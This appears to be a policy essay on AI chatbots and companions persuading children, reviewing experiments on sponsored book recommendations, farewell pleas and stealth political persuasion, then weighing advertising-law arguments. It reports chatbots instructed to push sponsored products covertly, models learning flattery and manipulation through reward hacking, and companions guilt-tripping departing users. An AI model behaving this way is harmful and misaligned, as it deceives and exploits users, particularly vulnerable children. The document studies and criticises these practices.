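The language model that writes the replies usually has no memory of its own. Each time the girl writes, the app sends the model her new message, the recent conversation, the company's instructions and any saved notes about her. The app adds facts to these notes as they chat, such as her name, interests and worries. The model can mention the broken dragon three weeks later because the app has sent it a note about the dragon.

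The model writes a reply based on everything in the bundle, and the girl's answer goes into the next bundle. If she says her mother will think the dragon costs too much, the model can suggest asking her grandmother instead. The system adjusts to her in this way throughout the conversation, although the model stays the same.

Companies also change the model itself, more slowly, by training it on people's ratings of replies and sometimes on other measures of success. A kind of reply that scores well becomes more likely for every user, so the girl may encounter a tactic that worked on other people.

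Kopp points out that much of this adjustment can happen without leaving a record. A parent who asked for the girl's data might find the note about the dragon, but not the model's momentary inference that she was wavering.

### Persuasion that a company orders and persuasion that a model learns

A company can instruct a model to persuade, for example by telling it to recommend a certain dragon whenever a child mentions a birthday. An investigator who obtained the instructions could see this.

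A model can also learn to persuade without being told to. If people give higher ratings to replies that flatter or agree with them, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it validate users' doubts and fuel their anger. Researchers call the general problem "social reward hacking", meaning that a system earns approval or attention through social cues such as flattery, even when this is bad for the user. Williams and colleagues, cited by Kopp, found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned targeted manipulation and deception.

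The company still chooses what to reward, but it may not know which tactics the model has learned. An investigator may find no contract or instruction calling for those tactics, and would have to test the system many times and look for a pattern in its replies.

### Selling books to adults

The clearest evidence on persuasion on a company's behalf comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. One in five books was randomly selected to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

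Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

| Condition | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that shows a sponsored book first but describes it neutrally | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
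| The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing a search page with a chatbot did little by itself to change the share of participants who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. All five models were about equally persuasive.

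In the condition with plain instructions to persuade, only 22% of participants said they had noticed any bias. *Ads that Talk Back* reports a similar result. Tang and colleagues (2024) modified ChatGPT to work personalised advertising into its replies, and adults had trouble noticing it.

The label and the warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, because the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Salvi and colleagues tested the label two weeks after the unlabelled version, on separately recruited participants, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment. A more explicit notice may work better, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent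 reduced its influence.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books warmly and linked them to what the participant had said. But the tactics most strongly associated with success were describing the other books flatly and attaching caveats to them. The chatbots rarely made things up. A chatbot could sell the purple dragon in the same way, by remarking that the other toys tend to break. Even a child who knew how advertisements praise products might not recognise this as selling.

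Participants could trade their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots created real conviction. The test is rough because most people in every condition chose the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share hardly changed in the search condition.

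The experiment involved a cheap book, a single session and adults who had never used the chatbot before. It shows that a chatbot can sell to adults who have no relationship with it, but it did not measure how much a relationship would increase sales, or how a seven-year-old would respond to several paragraphs about the merits of different toys.

### Which companies advertise in chat?

Kopp examined nine large companies in the first half of 2026, mostly through their own announcements and policies. Seven of them (Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI) showed advertising in AI chat or used chats to target advertising elsewhere, or probably did so. The table lists the arrangements she describes in the most detail, as of June 2026.

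| Company | Advertising and chat | Rule for users it identifies as minors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for users of the free version since February 2026, personalised by default | No advertisements during the test phase |
| Microsoft | Identifiable advertisements in Copilot | Advertisements may appear, but not personalised ones |
| Meta | Uses conversations with Meta AI to personalise advertising since December 2025 | Advertisers may target them only by age and location |
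| Snap | Advertisements related to the conversation in My AI; chat agents run by brands, announced in April 2026 | Kopp found no rule specific to AI |
| Amazon | Labelled sponsored results in its shopping assistant | Kopp found no rule specific to AI |
| Anthropic | Has committed to having none | Not needed |

Most of these advertisements are separate from the chatbot's own words. They resemble the conditions in which Salvi and colleagues only placed sponsored books first, which had little effect. In late 2025, however, the American retailer Walmart began testing paid recommendations inside its shopping assistant's replies, so a customer who asks for a good protein powder may get the name of a brand that paid. This doesn't necessarily mean that Walmart told the assistant to disparage the alternatives.

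The rules for minors work only if the company knows who is a minor. OpenAI relies on what users say about their age and on software that predicts it from their behaviour. Nobody outside the company has verified how accurate the predictions are. A seven-year-old who uses her mother's account might well be classified as an adult. OpenAI's promise to exclude minors applies only while it tests advertising, and the company has a strong financial reason to enlarge the audience later.

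It is less clear how much advertising companion apps carry. Character.AI introduced advertisements in 2025 and announced later that year that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18.

### "Before you go"

Companion apps also promote themselves, since most earn more when users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, another AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

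Five of the apps answered with some form of emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases on average. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did, so an operator can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users who want to leave.

The audit doesn't show whether the other companies instructed their models to behave this way or the models learned to. On Character.AI, users create many of the characters, so a user may also have written one to be clingy. The tactics appeared after a very short conversation, so they didn't depend on a long relationship with the user.

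The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Jessie's reply (opening or extract) | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
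| None (control) | – | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.2 | 16 |
| Saying that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.9 | 42 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.5 | 55 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.6 | 98 |
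| Pretending to hold the user back | 13% | "No, you're not going." | 1.6 | 63 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer, and appealing to curiosity worked best. When the tactics were more forceful, people often wrote back because they were annoyed. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect.

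Some of this extra conversation was people still trying to leave. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user said again that they wanted to go, often politely. The participants had also been told to say goodbye, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tactics work on someone who has their own reason to leave.

In a further experiment, the length of the earlier conversation made no difference to the effect. But a longer chat on a single day is very different from months of friendship, so this result does not settle whether attachment would strengthen the tactics.

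All the participants were adults. A child might find it harder to ignore a character that says it needs her, especially if adults have taught her not to walk away while someone is talking. She might also laugh and close the app. The children's apps that Radesky and colleagues examined used similar appeals, but neither study measured how children respond.

### Does a relationship make a chatbot more persuasive?

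A chatbot can persuade someone without having a relationship with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human persuaders, including elite debaters, in conversations about British politics with a median length of 14 minutes.

The largest relevant experiment gives little support to the idea, natural as it seems, that a familiar chatbot would be even more persuasive, as a liked presenter might be. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. Participants' trust in the assistant rose slightly over the first four weeks. The researchers then assigned some of them to a version that, for eight weeks, followed secret instructions to argue against their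 view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, close to zero. Another group used the ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot in a survey. That conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

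The main reason seems to be that the subject seldom came up. Despite the researchers' efforts, 40% of the people assigned to secret persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the instructions affected only the people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. The assistant also made its argument at most once in each relevant conversation, and tried not to arouse suspicion.

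Velez and colleagues therefore compared occasional hints with a direct argument. To learn whether familiarity makes a chatbot more persuasive, we would need to compare a familiar chatbot with an unfamiliar one making the same argument, which they did not do. Toys also differ from basic income because a seven-year-old may talk about them every day, which would give a chatbot far more chances to bring them up.

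An operator can also prompt users to discuss the subject it wants to persuade them about. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to secret persuasion had encountered the subject. The researchers then added to the app an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics, and the share almost doubled in the remaining three weeks. An app for children could create a similar opportunity to advertise by starting a conversation with a question about birthday presents.

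A change of opinion may also be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found no reliable link between how much they changed attitudes and how much they changed behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. Parents may care more about whether a child asks for a product than about how highly she rates it.

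Smaller experiments have varied how friendly or personal a chatbot is, with mixed results. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario. Each of the 407 participants got a version that was warm, tailored its advice, did both, or did neither. The neutral, untailored version was the most persuasive. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people rating chatbot dialogues found the chatbot less likeable and trustworthy when the dialogue contained claims about a relationship with the user. By contrast, Sasaki (2025) found in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* that attitudes changed most when people first had a getting-to-know-you session and then saw a second AI agent give in to the argument. The second agent may have had more effect than the session.

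These encounters were brief. Warmth from a stranger can seem false, and attachment takes longer to form. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 2,028 people used versions of the same model that researchers had set to be more or less warm and relationship-seeking. Attachment grew over the four weeks. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or over a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment.

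Adults become attached to chatbots, and chatbots can persuade adults. Attachment may increase persuasion, but the evidence for this is weak. A good test would run for months and have the same chatbot give the same advice to people who know it well and people who don't.

### What children believe about machines that talk

Young children tend to think that voice assistants are clever and have feelings, memories and preferences. Kopp cites a study by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) in which children aged 4 and 5 said they trusted a voice assistant more than a person for factual information. That trust is quite sensible, since the device regularly answers questions, but it becomes a problem if children extend it to advice about what to buy.

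Some children check what machines tell them. In *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), 63 American pupils, aged about 7 or from 12 to 14, questioned a chatbot about dinosaurs, astronomy or shoes. The pupils generally trusted it, but some first tested it with questions they could already answer. One seventh-grader asked how big a T. rex was and which dinosaurs could fly, and relied on the chatbot once it had answered correctly.

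This is a good way to test a chatbot's knowledge but a poor way to detect a motive behind its answers. A chatbot paid for by a toy company can pass easily, because accurate answers about dinosaurs don't conflict with the company's interests. The pupils had no particular reason to suspect a motive, so the study can't show whether they would have looked for one if money had been involved.

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of how people under 18 attribute human qualities to chatbots based on large language models. Children did this more readily when the chatbot had a human-like character, adapted its help to them or offered companionship. A chatbot that looked like an animal or a fantasy creature could have the same effect.

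Many children knew that the chatbot was a machine but still treated it as someone with feelings. When a conversation broke down, some explained the failure in human terms. A child who thinks of a chatbot as a person could in principle ask what it wants, which is the first step in recognising persuasion. But if she thinks of it as a friend, she will probably assume that it wants what is good for her. The review does not establish whether children ask this question or assume good intentions.

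Teenagers may like a relational style more than the adults in *CompanionSim* did. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read one conversation with a relational chatbot, which talked like a friend, and another with a chatbot that was open about being a machine. The relational chatbot appealed to them more, especially to those who were socially or emotionally vulnerable. Because they only read the conversations, the study shows which chatbot they preferred but not which one they would obey.

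AI toys bring the same technology to younger children. The earlier talking doll Hello Barbie chose from more than 8,000 recorded lines, whereas newer toys such as Curio's Gabbo can generate new sentences. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) gave 76 American children aged 7 to 9 a tool for designing a talking version of a toy they owned. Most made the toy kind and supportive. The children then asked it who it was, what it knew and whether it remembered them. When it got something wrong, they usually corrected it and tried again.

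These children were active participants, but they were talking to characters they had designed themselves, in a workshop led by teachers. With a toy from a shop, the company has written the character and instructions. Xiao and colleagues note that there is still little research on how children interact with such toys, and none of the research they describe measures whether a toy can change what a child wants.

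### When the robot is wrong

The best-known evidence that a machine can influence children's answers comes from robots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used a classic test of peer pressure in which participants make a simple visual judgement after hearing others give the wrong answer. The wrong answers came either from people or from three small humanoid robots. Adults often conformed to the people but resisted the robots. Children aged 7 to 9 conformed to the robots.

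Later work partly supports this difference. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reports that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies but not all. Agreeing with three robots about a picture is also quite different from wanting a toy that one chatbot has recommended, because a child may give the robots' answer to avoid standing out, without believing it.

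Children may not report their own conformity accurately. *Who will you imitate?* describes a school experiment in which children played a movement game with a robot that sometimes did odd things. Afterwards, the children said they had copied the robot more than the video showed. The researchers suspect that the children gave the answer they thought was right, which is a reason to observe children's behaviour as well as ask them about it.

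A little evidence links a robot's influence on children to its rapport with them. *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* varied whether a robot matched its speech to the child's and whether it told a story about itself. These behaviours affected how much young children used the robot's words in their own stories. This is the closest thing to a test of whether a relationship with a robot makes it more persuasive to children, but adopting a robot's words is a very mild form of influence.

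### Why the evidence still comes from adults

Persuasion experiments on chatbots based on large language models appear to have used only adults. Kopp wrote in June 2026 that this was true of every persuasion experiment in the literature, which is too broad if one counts robots and animated characters. Vollmer and colleagues tested children with robots in 2018, and *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (2023) concerned virtual characters that nudge teenagers.

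In the closest later study, published by González-Oliveras and colleagues in September 2026, 22 Swedish students with an average age of 16.5 worked through a geometry problem with a robot. They had recently learned the relevant theorem, and all of them produced evidence for the correct answer. The robot then told them that one angle was four times as large as another, when it was only twice as large, and defended this claim with up to six arguments.

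Fourteen of the 22 students accepted the wrong answer, three immediately and eleven after a debate. The result is striking because the robot was meant to avoid charm and claims of authority. But there was no control group, so we can't tell how many would have accepted the same answer from a classmate or a textbook. The students came from a single class, and 19 of them were boys. An experimenter in the room secretly chose the robot's lines from a script, so the study did not test a language model. A student unsure of her geometry also has more reason to defer than a child deciding what she wants for her birthday.

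No published trial seems to have tested whether a chatbot based on a language model can change what a minor buys, wants or does. The results on sponsored books, farewells and secret political persuasion all come from adults, so it would be wrong to apply their percentages to children.

Chatbots could affect children more than adults, since children conform to robots more readily and have less control over their impulses. But some tactics could work less well on children. Much of the chatbots' success with adults came from comparing books in writing, and a seven-year-old might not follow the comparison or might stop reading. Either result would fit Livingstone and Helsper's suggestion that different kinds of persuasion work at different ages. For example, a chatbot that failed to persuade a child by argument might succeed by saying that it loved the same things the child did.

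Researchers have good reasons to hesitate before secretly persuading children, but a useful trial could be harmless. Children could use a chatbot for some weeks, and then either that chatbot or an unfamiliar one could recommend one of two equally good stickers. If children were more likely to choose the recommended sticker when the familiar chatbot had suggested it, that would be the first direct evidence that their relationship with the chatbot made it more persuasive.

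## Which reasons for restricting advertising apply to persuasion through a relationship?

No experiment has yet shown that a child's attachment to a chatbot makes her easier to persuade. Some reasons for restricting advertising don't depend on such evidence, because they are objections to how a company treats a child, whether or not its methods work. Others require proof of harm, and most apply only if someone is selling something. A chatbot that a child likes may meet some of these conditions but not others, so each reason has to be tested separately.

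### Knowing that it is a machine

The argument that advertising to young children is unfair rests on the assumption that they cannot recognise an attempt to persuade them. A law that protects only children also rests on the assumption that anyone older can recognise such an attempt.

The assumption about children holds at least as well for a chatbot as for a commercial. A child may know that she is talking to a machine without knowing that it serves a company. Jayathilake and Ma describe a theory in which users first treat AI as a companion, then learn what it is useful for, and finally understand how it computes its answers. A child could reach the last stage without wondering who pays to run the chatbot.

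Even for adults, knowing that a chatbot is AI is much less useful against persuasion than knowing its goal. In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Almost all of them knew it was AI, and their support for the policy rose by about 13 points out of 100 whether or not they saw a label. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. The topics were political, and nobody knows whether a child could make the same use of such a notice.

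Only the assumption about older people fails. Most of the adults in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not notice that the chatbot was steering them. If it is unfair to persuade people who can't tell that it is happening, then hidden promotion in a chat is unfair to almost everyone, and the argument doesn't justify limiting the law to children. A rule forbidding hidden promotion at every age would be reasonable, but childhood would no longer be the reason for it.

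Children may still be less able than adults to use the information when someone points out the persuasion. Among the adults who noticed a bias when the chatbot openly pushed the sponsored books, 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored. The adults in the study knew what a sales pitch was but mostly failed to recognize this one, whereas a five-year-old may not yet have the concept. The argument therefore supports honesty about a chatbot's purpose for all users, and stricter rules for children too young to use that information. Researchers have not yet measured the age at which children become able to use it.

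The argument doesn't apply when nobody is trying to persuade, such as when a chatbot happens to tell a girl that ghosts are real.

### When the conversation is the product

The argument from harm applies directly when a chatbot promotes sugary cereal. The sugar does the same damage whoever recommends it, and a regulator could apply the same nutritional score as for advertisements.

Companion apps are a harder case because the company is selling the relationship. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, an essay in favour of strict regulation, points out that a more attached user is worth more to the company. A regulator can take a cereal commercial off the air without changing the cereal. But a companion's request for one more chat is both an advertisement for the conversation and part of it. Restricting that request changes the product, which is closer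 to toy safety regulation than to advertising law.

It is also harder to show that too much time with a companion is bad for children than that too much sugar is. We know what sugar does to teeth, and we can measure how much a child eats, but an hour with a companion might replace either an hour of sleep or an hour of crying alone. JCOTS found little evidence of harm across the population, and De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companions relieved loneliness because people felt heard.

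A regulator could object to a chatbot's pleas to stay without deciding how much conversation is good for a nine-year-old, because the operator is working against a choice the user has just typed. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the most engaged conversations. A single plea probably does little harm, since even the most effective one in their experiment kept adults for only about a minute and a half. Hearing one every bedtime could do a child more harm, though nobody has measured the effect.

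### Trust, families and secrets

The argument from trust applies when a child relies on someone for reasons unconnected with selling, and a company uses that reliance for its own ends. It fits a chatbot better than it fit Fred Flintstone. Fred only amused the child, but the chatbot has helped her with spelling for months and has usually been right, so she has good reason to believe what it tells her next.

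The evidence that attachment increases persuasion is weak, but that matters little to this argument. A doctor who takes a secret commission on a medicine wrongs the patient even if the patient would have bought it anyway. The reason may be that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes to the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. A company that markets its chatbot as a friend has chosen terms that hardly allow it to take commissions or to exploit a girl's affection to keep her online. The argument therefore applies even when the chatbot isn't selling a toy.

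The argument that advertising strains families applies only when persuasion leads children to ask their parents for things. A chatbot can go further than a commercial because it can help a child word the request and suggest whom to ask next. A parent who overhears a commercial also knows what prompted the request, but a parent who hasn't seen a private chat has to guess. When nothing is for sale, parents and children are more likely to quarrel about the chatbot itself. Issues in Science and Technology mentions an extreme example, an allegation that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a child in Texas to kill his parents after they limited his screen time. This single allegation doesn't show what chatbots usually say about parents' limits.

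The argument from personal data depends on the assumption that a company gathers information whose uses a child doesn't understand. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that allegedly described how the company could tell from teenagers' posts and activity when they felt anxious, useless or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A lonely teenager tells a companion about such feelings directly, so the company that runs it doesn't have to infer them.

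This strengthens the concern about data, but the usual remedies fit less well. A chatbot's memory threatens a girl's privacy, but it also lets the chatbot ask how her maths test went, which she may want. As Kopp points out, a system can also draw on patterns learned from millions of other people, and it may then need very little stored data about her.

The argument for keeping part of childhood free of selling also applies to persuasion through a relationship. If classrooms deserve this protection, a child's bedtime conversation with an AI companion presumably does too. But the argument is only against commerce, so it would not apply to a companion that a charity ran without advertisements, however attached the child became.

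### What separates persuasion from manipulation?

Everyone who wants to restrict some of this influence also wants to permit some, so they need a way to tell the two apart. Susser and colleagues distinguish kinds of influence by how openly they work. They define persuasion narrowly, as offering someone reasons she can evaluate, and coercion as leaving her only one reasonable option. She usually knows when either is happening.

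On Susser and colleagues' account, a manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. He can do this by lying, playing on her emotions, or framing true information to suit himself. They do not count nutrition labels as manipulation, but they think it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts the healthy food at eye level.

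Open pressure is a problem for this account. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the example of a father who tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He is open about what he wants, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim saw through it, and victims might then seem to have a duty to protect themselves. He proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to do something without caring whether the method shows them any reason they have for doing it.

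Carelessness is a better test of manipulation by software than secrecy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary algorithm that tests many versions of an app and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It could select tactics that we would call manipulative in a person, although nobody intended them. Philosophers disagree about whether this is real manipulation, but one answer is that it is if the designers took too little care to prevent it. Secrecy is also a poor test of manipulation with very young children, because a four-year-old could not easily discover most of the ways adults influence her. Even a teacher's game of tidying up before the song ends might count as hidden influence.

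Suppose a tutoring chatbot tells a ten-year-old that she got four of her last six fraction problems wrong and should do ten more before Friday's test. She can check the claim and think about the advice, so this is persuasion on either account. It would be different if the company had tested dozens of reminders and kept the one that brought the most children back, whether or not they needed the practice. Even if that reminder were true, the company would have chosen it without regard to whether it was.

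When a child says goodbye, a companion might answer "I exist solely for you, remember?", one of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested. The pressure is open, so it is manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account only if something else is hidden, perhaps the company's interest in longer chats or the fact that nobody will suffer when the child logs off. On Klenk's account, it is manipulation if the operator chose the plea without caring whether the child had any reason to stay. The plea works partly because people want to be polite. In the study, whose participants were adults, 54% of the conversations that continued after the plea and that the researchers read included a polite reply. One participant, faced with repeated pleas, assured the companion that it had "been more than enough".

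Suppose the toy company paid for the chatbot to suggest the purple dragon, and the girl doesn't know. The purpose is then hidden, and the chatbot is exploiting her sadness about the broken toy, even if everything it writes is true. If she understands that the company paid, and the chatbot tells her only that the dragon comes in purple, this is ordinary salesmanship and fairly close to persuasion. If nobody paid and the chatbot matched a toy to her tastes, it may just be a good suggestion.

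Calling something manipulation does not settle whether to forbid it. Susser and colleagues accept that a greater benefit can justify manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that manipulating a person does not always make her less autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence of it.

### Parents and teachers do it too

A ban on persuasion through a relationship would forbid most of what adults do to bring up children. Parents, teachers and friends influence children who love or trust them, and they don't always give reasons. Klenk thinks that parents of small children often manipulate them, in his sense of choosing whatever method works, and he suspects that this is often permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers for her. So a chatbot's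 influence can't be condemned just because it works through a relationship, or even because it involves some manipulation.

Whose interest the speaker serves matters more. One test is whether the speaker would give the same advice without gaining from it. A piano teacher earns money from lessons, but a good one will tell the parents when their son would be happier playing football. The tutoring chatbot passes if it tells the girl to stop once she has mastered fractions. The companion fails if its operator keeps the plea because it lengthens sessions. The suggestion about the dragon fails if the chatbot made it only because of the payment.

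People don't always pass this test either. The father who dreads New York may mainly want to spare himself the worry, and many parents push their children towards ambitions they abandoned themselves. But parents usually have to live with the results, and a teacher answers to a school and to families who can look at the homework. The chatbot's operator never meets the girl and can use the same tactic on millions of others. Although the father's guilt trip isn't admirable, these differences justify holding the company to a stricter standard.

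The test also misses some things that worry parents. A charity could build a chatbot to win children over to a religion or a diet, sincerely believing that this was good for them. The chatbot would pass the test, but many parents would be furious because they object to the charity shaping their children's beliefs. The reasons for restricting advertising do little to settle who may shape a child's beliefs. The test is also hard to apply when nobody can say with confidence what is in the child's interest, as when she asks whether to forgive a friend.

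Turning the test into law is difficult too. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises a North Carolina bill that would give platforms a "duty of loyalty" to their users. ITIF calls the wording vague and expects companies that fear liability to make companions harder for minors to use, and perhaps for everyone. This is a fair criticism of a general duty, but legislators could avoid much of the problem by using the test to pick out particular practices, such as pleading with a user who says goodbye or taking an undisclosed commission. A court could then apply the rule without deciding what is good for a child.

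### Lonely children and teenagers with secrets

ITIF points out that an AI companion is available when friends and family are not, and that it lets people try out sides of themselves they would hide elsewhere. A restriction that removed these benefits could hurt the children it was meant to protect. Lonelier children more often turn to a chatbot before any person, so they may benefit most from a good companion and also be the most vulnerable to one that exploits their loneliness.

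The point is a strong objection to banning emotionally immersive companions for minors, the option preferred in Issues in Science and Technology. It is a weak objection to a rule against pleading, because the wellbeing app Flourish offers company without pleading. Long sessions and advertisements help to pay for free apps, though, so operators might start charging if such a rule shortened sessions, and lonely children from poor families would be the first to lose out. Broadcasters gave a similar warning about children's programmes.

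A 16-year-old can also claim a right to find things out without telling her parents. She may want to ask about contraception, or about a father who drinks. Opponents of the Kids Online Safety Act, an American bill that passed the Senate in 2024 but not the House, warned that it could cut vulnerable young people off from information and communities they needed. Letting parents read the chats might be dangerous for her, even if it would be sensible for a seven-year-old.

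Putting the duty on the company helps because a rule against hidden commissions doesn't take information away from teenagers or require reports to their parents. If the rule covers users of every age, it also doesn't require age checks, which ITIF notes children can get round with a parent's details. Adults, too, fail to notice hidden promotion. This weakened the unfairness argument as a case for protecting children in particular, but it makes a rule for everyone easier to defend.

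Age limits make more sense for protections that only small children need, but even for those, there is no special reason to set the limit at 13. Issues in Science and Technology describes COPPA's limit of 13 as a political compromise that drew partly on the rules for children's television. It was not based on the age at which people can recognize that a friend is trying to persuade them.

The table shows how far each reason carries over to a chatbot that a child likes.

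| Reason | What it assumes | Does this hold for the chatbot? | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Children can't recognise the attempt, and older people can | Adults often miss it too; sometimes there is no attempt to recognise | Strongly to hidden promotion, but at every age; extra protection for children too young to use an explanation |
| Harm from the product | More of the product is bad for children, and the message makes them consume more | Yes for unhealthy food; uncertain for companionship | Fully to harmful products; for the relationship itself, mainly to pleas that work against a goodbye |
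| Strain on families | Persuasion leads to requests and quarrels | Plausible, and the chatbot can coach the child, but nobody has measured it | Well when something is for sale; otherwise the quarrel is about the chatbot |
| Abuse of trust | A company exploits trust that the child gave for other reasons | Yes, and the trust may rest on months of real help | Furthest of all, including when the company gains only from longer use |
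| Freedom from commercial pressure | Children should have places where nobody is selling | Yes if the operator profits from what the chatbot says | Well to commercial chatbots; not to a charity's |
| Personal data | Companies use information in ways a child doesn't understand | Yes, and she volunteers more of it | Stronger as a reason, but rules about stored data cover only part of the problem |

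## Would labelling advertising, or keeping it apart, work in a conversation?

Regulators have two old remedies for advertising that a child might not recognise. They can make the advertiser label it, or they can apply the separation principle, which requires the broadcaster to keep it apart from the programme. A label helps only if the child notices it and understands it, it brings her persuasion knowledge to mind while she is still watching or reading, and that knowledge changes what she wants or does. For their interviews in Liverpool, Coates and colleagues drew on a similar model whose last conditions are the ability and the motivation to resist.

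Researchers have tested labels on children several times, but with television, videos and social media posts. The best trial with a chatbot used adults.

### Noticing a label and understanding it

In *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy*, Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020) showed a vlog to 258 visitors aged 7 to 16 at a science museum in Amsterdam. In the vlog, a YouTuber makes pizzas at a well-known chain for a school lunch. For about half the children, the video began with a ten-second notice, in white letters on a black screen, that the company had paid him to advertise. The others first saw a black screen without text.

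Of the children shown the notice, 78% later said there had been some text, but so did 14% of those who weren't shown one. When the researchers offered a choice of wordings, 71% of the children who remembered a text picked the right one. So only about 55% of the children shown the notice both noticed it and took in what it was about.

Teenagers did no better in the Fanta experiment with 406 Dutch pupils, reported in *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* (van Reijmersdal and van Dam, 2020). A label appeared at the top of the video for the first ten seconds, and about half the pupils shown it could identify it afterwards. One version stated that the YouTuber "is paid to promote Fanta during this video", and a longer version added "to make you like Fanta". The pupils then rated, from 1 to 6, how far they thought the video was advertising and how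 far it was meant to make people like, want or buy Fanta.

| Label | Younger pupils: is it advertising? | Younger pupils: is it meant to persuade? | Older pupils: is it advertising? | Older pupils: is it meant to persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Paid to promote Fanta | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Paid to promote Fanta, to make you like it | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

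The older pupils could work out the video's purpose once they knew about the payment, while the younger ones needed the label to state it. The paper gives the older group's ages as 15 and 16, but their average age was 14.4, so the groups were probably divided between 13 and 14. Some of the younger pupils may also have repeated the label without thinking, since one question asked whether the video was meant to make people like Fanta.

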